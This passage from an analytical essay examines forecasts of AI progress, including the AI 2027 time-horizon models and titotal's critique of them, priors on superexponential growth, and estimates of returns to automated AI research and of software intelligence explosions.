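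Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for expecting acceleration. First, METR had measured a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, though from few data points, compared with 7 months since 2019. Second, for people, the gap in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks seems smaller than between one-day and two-day tasks. The forecasters were unsure whether this holds for AI, which had relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

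### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, pointed out that "superexponential" describes infinitely many curves and that the forecast gave little reason for choosing this one. Written as an equation, the 10% rule becomes

H(t) = H₀ / (1 − αt/T₀)^6.58,

where H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the 10% reduction. (The exponent is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9.) The horizon becomes infinite at t = T₀/α, which is 45 months for a first doubling of 4.5 months. H₀ does not appear in that date. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the median arrival of a superhuman coder was still 2035.

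*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a system with a tiny horizon must be on an earlier, slower part of the same curve. This answers the nanosecond example. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, so running the 10% rule backwards gives a first doubling of 16 years and an infinite horizon after 163 years. It also means that the starting horizon, the doubling time and α are not independent guesses, although the simulation treated them that way.

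The original model fixed α at exactly 10%. titotal considered this one of the model's most influential numbers and objected that the model included no uncertainty about it, which Lifland's revision then added. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters, and both fitted closely. The curve that followed the AI 2027 rule, with an α of 8.4%, reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other had a horizon of a few months in that year. A forecaster who is sure of acceleration still has to choose between these curves, and counting parameters doesn't help because both have the same number.

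The stated reasons did not convince titotal either. Under the 10% rule, doubling from one month should take about 60% as long as doubling from one day. titotal doubted this even for people, since an amateur can finish many one-week jobs by following tutorials but a one-year job requires experience. AI systems learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. The recent speed-up could be a move to a faster exponential or a temporary boost. Another argument was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, but shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, which weakens the case for faster-than-exponential growth. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

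The group accepted that its thinking on acceleration had been underdeveloped and that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence for acceleration. Yet it concluded in its response that 45% had been too low, now relying on two conceptual arguments. The first was that the horizon must eventually become infinite. The second was that extending the horizon from 1 minute to 2 depends mostly on specialised knowledge, which has to be acquired subject by subject, while extending it from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends mostly on general long-horizon skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. The group expected these skills to improve together, and so more suddenly.

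Corrections moved the dates much more than this change of mind did. The group fixed errors found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few it had found itself. Lifland's median in the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Nine months of the shift in the median came from one bug that titotal's work exposed. The model assumed that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 in 2025 and would speed it up by 8.5 once a superhuman coder arrived, but its interpolation made the factor 3.06 at the halfway point, when Lifland had intended 1.87.

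The same bug affected how well each curve seemed to fit past data. When extended back to 2022, the faulty formula implied that AI tools had slowed research to about 0.6 times its normal speed. With the bug, the exponential curve matched METR's older measurements fairly well and the superexponential curve matched badly. After the group fixed it, the superexponential fit improved and the exponential fit worsened, at least for the earliest systems. The response called the good fit largely luck, since nobody had tested it before publication. A poor fit to past data can therefore come from an error elsewhere in the model rather than from the wrong growth curve.

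### Does the time horizon have to become infinite?

The group's main argument uses METR's definition of a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it. Suppose AI systems will one day outperform people at tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no task length at which it starts to fail. If people build it after a finite amount of AI progress, the horizon must go from finite to infinite within that progress, which exponential growth can't do. Growth must therefore become faster than exponential at some point. METR's researchers made a similar argument when they introduced the time horizon.

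However, METR's horizon depends on an AI's absolute success rate, not on whether it outperforms people. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in 2025 that an AI whose success keeps falling on longer tasks will have a finite horizon, even if it is much better than people at every length. Suppose people and an AI both fail at a constant rate per hour of task, and the AI's rate is one tenth of theirs. The AI is then better at every length, but its horizon is only ten times as long as theirs.

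Ord replies that an infinite horizon may only mean 100% reliability on the measured tasks, which would be valuable but isn't infinite ability. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) is 0.22 divided by the hourly failure rate. Reducing failures from 1% an hour to 0.5% doubles the horizon from 22 hours to 45, and reducing them to zero makes it infinite. The failure rate could also keep halving at regular intervals without ever reaching zero, in which case the horizon would grow exponentially.

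The group accepts part of this. It expects the time horizon to accelerate because METR measures tasks in human time, but not every measure of ability. Its best guess is that Epoch's index of many benchmarks rises by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it). So a singularity in the time horizon would not by itself be an intelligence explosion.

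They dispute that the success rate must keep falling as tasks get longer. It could instead rise, or fall and then level off above 80%, and either would make the 80% horizon infinite. Lifland considered human coders working at 100 times normal speed. If a coder at normal speed succeeds at a task with probability q, and the faster coder can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^100, which exceeds 80% whenever q is above 1.6%. At a million times normal speed, q needs to be only 1.6 in a million.

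The example works only if q stays above these values however long the task gets. If a person's chance of success halves with every extra month, it falls to 1.6% after about six months and to 1.6 in a million after 19. A millionfold speed-up would then lengthen the 80% horizon only about 60-fold, from a third of a month to 19 months. This case is pessimistic, because coders who checked each part before starting the next would do much better than coders who restarted the whole task. Still, the argument depends on how errors accumulate in very long projects, which METR's data don't cover.

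A physicist who reads the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman coder does not need an infinite time horizon. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software has done 10 years of it, so an AI that reliably does 10-year tasks is beyond any individual. Similarly, the best chess programs have finite ratings even though they are far better than any human.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, answered with a simple model in which people and AI both make steady progress on a task. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but then progresses more slowly. Its horizon is the point where the person catches up. Suppose the AI's head start is worth 10 hours of human progress. If it then progresses at half the human rate, the person catches up after 20 hours. At 75% of the human rate this takes 40 hours, and at 90% it takes 100. At 100% the person never catches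 up, so the horizon becomes infinite even though the AI's rate of progress has only doubled.

The physicist doubted that progress is steady. In studies that give AI systems more computing power per problem, success rises roughly with the logarithm of that power and then reaches a ceiling. If people and AI both slow down over time, the point where one catches up with the other depends on the shapes of both curves, which nobody has measured on year-long tasks. The simple model still makes it plausible that horizons could rise sharply without a dramatic change in ability, but it can't be used to predict when.

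The same reader defended exponential growth as the "maximal-entropy trend". Maximum entropy is a rule for choosing the probability distribution that assumes the least beyond certain known facts. If a forecaster knows only the average and spread of yearly growth in the logarithm of the horizon, and assumes they are the same every year, the rule gives exponential growth with random noise. But whether average growth stays the same is the point in dispute, so the rule gives no independent reason to prefer the exponential.

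Another reader gave a better argument for it from Moore's law, the trend towards more transistors per chip. Better computers helped engineers design better chips, so a forecaster in the 1970s could have predicted that the growth rate would rise, but growth stayed roughly exponential. This is only one technology, and the chip industry deliberately planned around the trend. Still, the example shows that a feedback loop can exist for decades without the growth rate rising, because other things get harder at the same time.

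The infinite-horizon argument also leaves the timing open. Growth could stay exponential until just before horizons become infinite and then jump. Lifland thought the acceleration would more likely become noticeable earlier, probably once horizons reach weeks or months, but he called this an intuition from his own coding experience. Kokotajlo pointed out that even a forecaster who expects a sudden jump should be uncertain about its date, so the probability that it has already happened should rise gradually. That is a good reason to give acceleration some weight at every horizon, and more at horizons of years than at horizons of hours, but it does not yield a particular number such as 45%.

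### From three shapes to one number

The group's next model, released in December 2025, replaced the three shapes with a continuous parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor d. Each doubling of the time horizon requires d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. Growth is exponential at d = 1, superexponential below 1 and subexponential above it. The headline milestone also changed, from the superhuman coder to the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff but need not be as fast or cheap as the superhuman coder.

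In the 2025 forecast, d could only be 0.9, 1 or 1.1. Lifland's median is now 0.92, and he rejected values like 0.7 because they fit past data badly and seemed too aggressive. As with p, a smooth prior on d gives exact exponential growth (d = 1) zero probability, but values just above or below 1 produce almost the same growth over 20 doublings.

Simplicity influenced the choice of equation. Lifland estimated how hard successive doublings would be before checking what his estimates implied. They suggested that the equation was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. The group tried other functions but kept the equation because it found none that matched his intuitions better and was about as simple.

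To see how much d matters, suppose the 80% horizon starts at half an hour, effective compute grows steadily, and the first doubling takes 5.5 months, which was Lifland's median in December. He estimates that an automated coder needs a horizon of 125 years, which is about 19 doublings away.

| d | Months to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 48 |
| 0.92 | 55 |
| 0.95 | 68 |
| 1.00 | 104 |
| 1.05 | 167 |

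Raising d from 0.92 to 1 adds about four years. The full model can add more because its growth in computing power and staff slows over time, so a later arrival means more of the work happens in the slower years. When Kokotajlo set d to 1 and kept his other parameters, the automated coder arrived in 2034 instead of 2029. One critic who did the same on the project's website got 2042. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing d alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

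These runs change d but hold the required horizon fixed, and fixing it may be wrong. Kokotajlo argued that someone who insists on exponential growth needs a different interpretation of the horizon, since on the natural one an exponential never produces an AI that outperforms people at every length. He was therefore unsure whether to keep his threshold when he changed the slope. A reader of the December post made the related point that the arguments for a low d concern how quickly the horizon rises with effective compute and do not show that automating coding requires less effective compute. If long horizons are easier to reach than expected, a forecaster might conclude that a given horizon indicates less ability and raise the threshold. A model with a fixed threshold turns all of the acceleration in the horizon into an earlier date.

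The current doubling time matters as much as d. Kokotajlo thought the doubling time had been about 4 months since companies began scaling up reinforcement learning, and with that value his exponential run reached the automated coder in 2030. He leaned against treating the faster pace as evidence of a low d, because other benchmarks had also sped up, including ones he had no reason to expect to accelerate, and because he expected the boost from reinforcement learning to be temporary.

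METR's note instead leaves out the time horizon. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and the main benefit here is that none of the 8 describes how the time horizon accelerates. The AI Futures Project replied to similar complaints about complexity that it would otherwise have to adjust for the missing factors by intuition. Both have a point, although including a factor in a model does not improve the guess about its size.

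### Changes from data and changes from assumptions

With Lifland's parameters, the December model predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive in December 2031, almost five years later than in the superexponential case of the AI 2027 model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the difference.

| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
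| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
| Revised parameters, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the delay came from the measured 80% time horizon growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. Most of the rest came from changes to the model. For example, the earlier version had assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find. Both versions used superexponential growth in this comparison, so the prior on the growth curve's shape did not cause the delay.

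By April 2026 the group estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. In the simplified calculation above, replacing 5.5 months with 4.25 moves the forecast date for a 125-year horizon forward by about 12 months if d is 0.92 and by about 24 months if d is 1. New measurements of the current pace move an exponential forecast more than an accelerating one because the accelerating forecast depends more on future doublings being shorter.

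In August the group began relying less on the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave two reasons: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree strongly about whether growth will be superexponential. The forecast now combines three estimates of the effective compute that an automated coder needs, one based on the time horizon, one on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes those companies' engineers). Each author assigns weights to the three, and uplift gets the most. The forecast therefore still uses a prior over models, but much of that prior now concerns which trend to extrapolate.

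The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would take 18 months, 3 months less. The same change shortened Lifland's 2025 forecast by 36 months, because the horizon had to double 16 times. The disagreement about acceleration matters much less when the chosen measure is already close to its target.

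But nobody knows the current uplift well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 had an average of 4. With his other estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 would put the automated coder 44 months away, and an uplift of 4 would put it 13 months away. The doubling time is also uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model was above its long-run trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 partly out of deference to colleagues. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Uncertainty about the shape of growth has partly become uncertainty about current uplift, which better studies of engineers at work could reduce.

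The full model still accelerates near the end. It models the share of coding tasks AI can do as a logistic curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually does all of them. This resembles the assumption behind the infinite horizon, that AI will one day match people on every task, but it affects the predicted date much less in the uplift method.

The August update slightly shortened the group's timelines. Some revisions responded to evidence, such as the uplift surveys and a forthcoming test of how well AI systems judge which research to pursue. That test led Lifland to expect this judgment to improve faster. Other revisions changed assumptions. The new model allows for the time it takes to train a system before software improvements can take effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The group also stated that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible,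 so the dates exclude any delay from regulation.

Another correction removed a form of double counting. The model had treated the current pace of progress as the pace human researchers would achieve alone. If AI already speeds up research, some of the measured growth in the time horizon comes from that help, so the model counted it once in the human-only pace and again when it added AI's help to the projection. A forecaster could make the same mistake with the shape of the growth curve. On seeing the trend steepen, they might raise both the prior on superexponential growth and the estimate of AI's help, although a single cause could explain the steepening.

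Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would be, since the methods share most of one model and he chose the parameters for all of them. The update acknowledges that the authors may have leaned towards values that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Brendan Halstead, who published his own parameters for the first time in August, thought the model was too confident. It gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the probability of a date after January 2035.

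## How does the prior on returns to AI research set the chance of an intelligence explosion?

An automated coder would speed up AI research, but the research would not necessarily keep accelerating. Each software improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, while the remaining improvements get harder to find. The returns parameter r measures which effect is stronger. Without more hardware, research keeps accelerating only if r is above 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

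### Why the threshold is 1

Most models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is software efficiency, so doubling A halves the computing power needed for the same result. L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and when λ is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Economists call this kind of growth semi-endogenous, because research drives it but steady percentage growth requires ever more researchers.

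If the number of researchers grows exponentially, software efficiency eventually does too, at r = λ/β times the rate. If r = 1.2 and the number of researchers doubles every year, software efficiency eventually doubles 1.2 times a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth exponent p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last.

This changes once AI does the research, because better software then supplies more researchers. Ord sets out the step. On a fixed stock of chips C, the amount of AI labour is L = CA, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

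dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

The growth exponent is now 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, that factor is 0.87 at r = 1.2 and 1.15 at r = 0.8. But r = 1.2 with β = 1 requires λ = 1.2, and Jones's λ cannot exceed 1. The table therefore uses a fixed λ, with β calculated from r. The first doubling takes one month.

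| r | λ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Infinite efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | Month 9 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 7.8 months | Month 18 |
| 1 | Any | 1 | 10 months | Never |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.09 | 15 months | Never |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.19 | 25 months | Never |

Even at r = 0.8, software efficiency rises about a thousandfold in one to two years, because the first doubling is so fast. So several years' worth of progress could still happen in one year, even though an r below 1 rules out a lasting acceleration on fixed chips. To judge how likely that is, the forecaster also needs to know how much research speeds up when AI takes over the research.

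The threshold for r is 1 only if doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. But better software can also make each AI researcher more capable. If doubling efficiency had the same effect as two doublings of researchers, progress would accelerate at any r above 0.5. So two forecasters who define software progress differently can report the same r and mean different things by it.

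### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate returns to research is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough calculations. The method is exact when both quantities grow exponentially, and it can mislead if λ is small. Davidson used it in his 2023 compute-centric model.

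Cunningham and colleagues use it too. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. But they also list other estimates of how fast training software improves, which give very different values of r. In the table below, research effort doubles or triples each year, the range they report for staff growth at leading AI companies.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
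|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier scale) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. The rows measure somewhat different things, and the small-scale figure is the least relevant to leading companies. Without that figure, r still ranges from 0.8 to 3.3.

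Longer records of other kinds of software could help, but their research input can be hard to define. Erdil and colleagues examined US productivity, computer chess and several other areas of software research. For chess, they had to decide whether to count only the people who work on the best chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower group usually grows faster because it starts smaller. If it doubles three times while the wider field doubles once, the same progress in chess gives an r three times as high with the wider measure.

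Leaving out an input also distorts the estimate. If researchers made progress partly because they had more computing power for experiments, an analyst who attributes all of that progress to staff growth will overestimate r. This is a serious problem for forecasts of a software explosion, in which computing power stops growing.

More sophisticated statistics can do little about these problems. Jones's equation has three unknown parameters, so an analyst needs at least four measurements of software efficiency, and more if the measurements are noisy. The results also depend on how the analyst models the noise. For example, the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks, and an analyst who assumes small, smooth fluctuations can misinterpret such a jump.

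Erdil and colleagues propose that a measure of research input should at least predict progress better than a model with λ = 0, in which research has no effect. They found that often no available measure passes this test. This means that such data can hardly distinguish a high r from a low one, not that research is useless. They recommend Bayesian methods when data are this scarce, and the results then depend largely on the prior.

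In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) read the evidence more optimistically, concluding that the feedback from AI researchers could overcome diminishing returns without any additional chips. They also found possible ways around two further obstacles: the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and the computing power that experiments need. A possible workaround is weaker evidence than a measured r, though, because nobody has yet seen research continue for long with far more labour and no more computing power.

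### Davidson and Houlden's prior

Davidson and Houlden (2025) forecast the explosion's size in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Their model begins when AI can do all AI research. It has three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up in software progress, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They gave each a range, drew random values many times and counted the outcomes. They estimated a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress would.

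They gave r a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, which makes an r between 0.5 and 1 as probable as one between 1 and 2. The median is 1.2, and the bounds are a factor of three below and above it. To reach the median, Davidson started from an estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision. He raised it to about 4, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI and because companies keep improving models after pretraining. He then lowered it to 1.2, because computing power would no longer grow and returns usually diminish faster as a field matures. Several of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1.

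For a log-uniform prior with median m and bounds a factor of k away on each side, the share above 1 is

1/2 + ln m / (2 ln k).

With m = 1.2 and k = 3, this is 0.5 + 0.182/2.197, or 58%. The next table shows how that share changes with the prior.

| Prior on r | Probability that r is above 1 |
|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 0.4 to 3.6 (Davidson and Houlden) | 58% |
| Lognormal, 90% of it between 0.4 and 3.6 | 61% |
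| Log-uniform, 0.33 to 3 (median 1) | 50% |
| Log-uniform, 0.2 to 3.6 | 44% |
| Log-uniform, 0.4 to 2 | 43% |
| Uniform in r, 0.4 to 3.6 | 81% |
| Uniform in 1/r, over the same range | 33% |

The last two rows matter most. If λ = 1, then 1/r is β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. A forecaster who treats every β in the range as equally likely gets 33%, while one who treats every r as equally likely gets 81%, yet both could say they had no opinion within the range. The log-uniform prior avoids this conflict, because a distribution that is flat in log r is also flat in log(1/r), but its answer still depends on the bounds.

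The probability is close to one half because the second term of the formula shrinks as k grows, so the result approaches 50% whatever the median is. A figure of 58% therefore mostly reflects great uncertainty about r, and choosing a median of 1.2 instead of 1 raises it slightly. The headline probability of 60% describes a different event. A large initial speed-up can compress three years of progress into one even if r is a little below 1, and software can hit its limits before that happens even if r starts above 1.

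In this kind of model, r also falls as software approaches its limits, so it may start above 1 but not stay there. Suppose r falls by the same amount with each tenfold gain in efficiency and reaches zero after ten such gains, which Davidson equates with about ten years of progress at recent rates. An r that starts at 1.2 then drops below 1 before efficiency has risen 50-fold. For the acceleration to last through three tenfold gains, r has to start above 1.43, and only 42% of Davidson and Houlden's prior lies there. That share falls to 27% if r reaches zero after six tenfold gains, and rises to 51% if it takes twenty.

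The distance to the limits is even harder to estimate than r. Davidson asked various people how software could become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains might be, then had others review the results. In the comments on the paper's LessWrong post, he granted that the real uncertainty was much wider than the range in his simulation, which should put more probability on very large explosions. Lukas Finnveden had made a similar point.

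A commenter there objected that the paper had far more mathematical detail than its evidence could support, and that casual readers would overestimate how much was known. The commenter also said the paper contained no evidence about the limits that determine how large an explosion would be. Another argued that the result depends almost entirely on the parameters, so an informal guess would work just as well.

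Davidson removed "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting exactly how big the explosion would be, and agreed to add warnings about guesswork. But he rejected the claim that there was no evidence about the explosion's size. Ten tenfold gains would be more than many technologies have achieved and comparable to the whole history of computing hardware, which is a reason to expect r to fall below 1 before then. He also defended the simulation because a precise model shows what the guesses imply and lets other people enter their own guesses.

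That defence is sound but limited. A reader who thinks r is probably 0.8 can work out the consequences, which would be hard with an informal guess. But drawing random values from a prior adds no information about r. Davidson and Houlden's 60% estimate is a careful summary of their judgments, and new measurements would change it only by changing those judgments.

### More researchers, or more sectors

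*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by Epoch AI, challenges another part of the model, the assumption that λ is constant. Under that assumption, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether a company has a thousand or a billion. Epoch AI finds this implausible, because additional researchers help only if someone can split the work into separate useful tasks and combine the results. Epoch AI still considers a technological explosion probable once AI automates research.

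In Jones's equation, this means λ shrinks as L grows. Since r = λ/β, r shrinks too, even if software is far from its limits. If λ fell by half, an r of 1.2 would become 0.6. Past data provide little evidence about this, because human research staffs have never grown as fast as a population of AI researchers could. However, Erdil and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies which found that returns to added research input at any given time diminish fairly strongly.

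Davidson's 2023 model allows for more feedback than models with a fixed stock of chips, because spending, chips and software all improve. In this model, the length of takeoff depends on how fast effective compute grows and on the gap between the effective compute AI needs for 20% automation and for full automation. If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If effective compute grows a thousandfold a year, takeoff lasts 16 months. The forecast therefore depends on the prior over the size of the gap as well as on the returns to research, and forecasters cannot observe the gap in advance.

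Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, generalise Jones's equation to a network of sectors whose research helps each other. Suppose that making software 1% better speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.3%, and that better chips have the same effects in reverse. Neither sector would accelerate alone. But if both get 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster, which is enough for acceleration. (In general, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of such effects exceeds 1.)

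Higher output can also pay for more research and computing. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reached a singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation spreads to more tasks fast enough.

Software, chips and investment together could produce explosive growth even if software alone could not, so the probability that software's r exceeds 1 is not the same as the probability of explosive growth. An explosion that depends on all three would probably take longer, because companies have to build factories and power plants. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

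### Is the loop already strong enough?

Davidson and Houlden start from full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation already produces a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no growth in outside inputs. In their simplest calibration, this happens if

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of log efficiency) > 1.

Across past models, Epoch's benchmark index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. With r = 1, the loop is strong enough for an intelligence explosion if each additional index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would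 have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a rough estimate of the real gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so they conclude that current loops are too weak, though they are getting stronger.

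The margin is smaller than it looks because the calculation also depends on r. The table multiplies the three terms for several estimates of how much AI helps. The two lower estimates come from a METR survey of technical workers. An r of 2.1 corresponds to the tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency, with research effort still tripling.

| Productivity gain from AI over 16 points | Loop strength at r = 1 | Loop strength at r = 2.1 |
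|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the highest pair of estimates exceeds 1. Someone who believed both would conclude, from the same equation and the same paper's figures, that the acceleration had already become self-sustaining. Both estimates are open to doubt. Research needs computing power as well as labour, so making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple research effort. One estimate cited in the paper puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If effort responds to labour in that proportion, the 9% per point falls to 3%.

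The average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return over those points would be 17% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to rise as AI gets better at research. METR's October finding of a speed-up at Anthropic came after their paper and fits this expectation, but it does not give the gain per index point.

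Newer data also complicate the estimate of r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this compute is a large part of research effort, effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, and the same software progress implies a lower r. Cunningham and colleagues left this compute out because they did not know how much companies spend on it. They ask companies to publish that spending, the training compute of recent models, and the share of technical advances that AI makes.

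A loop strength above 1 might not last either. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no computing power, total efficiency at most doubles. Progress would speed up and then slow down again, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They also think AI progress may accelerate on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, well before it does on tasks that depend on judgment. In that case, an estimate of r based on coding and optimisation would be good for that kind of capability but might not hold for others.

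### Neutral, but not simple

None of these priors on r is a simplicity prior. Davidson and Houlden accept one equation and spread probability over its parameter, without giving extra weight to values that would shorten the equation. Cunningham and colleagues get the special-looking value r = 1 because they divide two rounded growth rates that both happen to be threefold. Neither paper assigns probability to exponential growth as a separate law.

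A simplicity prior favors versions of Jones's equation with fewer parameters, but two such versions give opposite forecasts. The first sets β to zero and λ to 1, so that ideas never get harder to find. Erdil and colleagues point out that this is Paul Romer's 1990 model. With AI doing the research, it becomes dA/dt = δCA², which is hyperbolic growth, so an explosion is certain. The second sets λ to zero, so that research has no effect and automating it cannot cause an explosion.

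Evidence counts against setting either β or λ to zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on fields from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more research, so β is probably not zero. Almost nobody believes that λ is zero, but that judgement rests on general knowledge of how research works, because Erdil and colleagues often could not reject a λ of zero from the data. A forecaster who relied on the Occam factor alone could therefore end up favouring a model in which research has no effect on progress.

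The log-uniform prior is more neutral than these choices in the limited sense that it treats r and 1/r alike, but it still assumes a centre and a range. With the same threefold bounds, the probability that r exceeds 1 would be 50% if the prior were centred on Cunningham and colleagues' r of 1, and up to 79% if it were centred on the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite.

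## Does the choice of equation decide the answer in advance?

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, Jones's equation reduces to dA/dt = kA^p. With a smooth prior on p, this equation gives zero probability to steady exponential growth, which needs p = 1, and to acceleration that never reaches infinity. In his August 2026 paper, Ord examined how much of the predicted singularity comes from this choice of equation.

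### A smooth prior or a lump at p = 1

Suppose a study of past progress estimates p at 1.05, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1. One forecaster starts with a uniform prior on p from 0 to 2. Others put a lump of probability on p = 1 and spread the rest evenly over the same range. By the Savage–Dickey ratio, the data favour p = 1 over the uniform alternative by about 7 to 1, because they raise the uniform prior's density at p = 1 from 0.5 to 3.5.

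| Prior probability that p is exactly 1 | Exponential | Singular | Slower than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| 10% | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| 30% | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| 80% | 97% | 2% | 1% |

With the smooth prior, an estimate of p barely above 1 makes a singularity more likely than not, but assigning just 10% of the prior probability to p = 1 makes exponential growth the more likely outcome.

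More precise data would not settle this disagreement. Suppose a later study puts p at 1.005 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The estimate is again half a standard deviation above 1, so the forecaster with the smooth prior still gives a singularity a 69% probability. The forecaster with the 30% lump lowers that probability from 17% to 2%.

They would agree on more practical questions after the second study, though. With a first doubling time of one year, capability rises a millionfold within 15 years only if p is above about 1.046. After the first study, the smooth prior gives this a 51% chance and the 30% lump gives it 13%, but after the second, both put it near zero. At p = 1.005, twenty doublings take 19.4 years, compared with 20 under exponential growth, and A becomes infinite only after 289 years, so nobody planning for the next few decades could tell this growth from an exponential.

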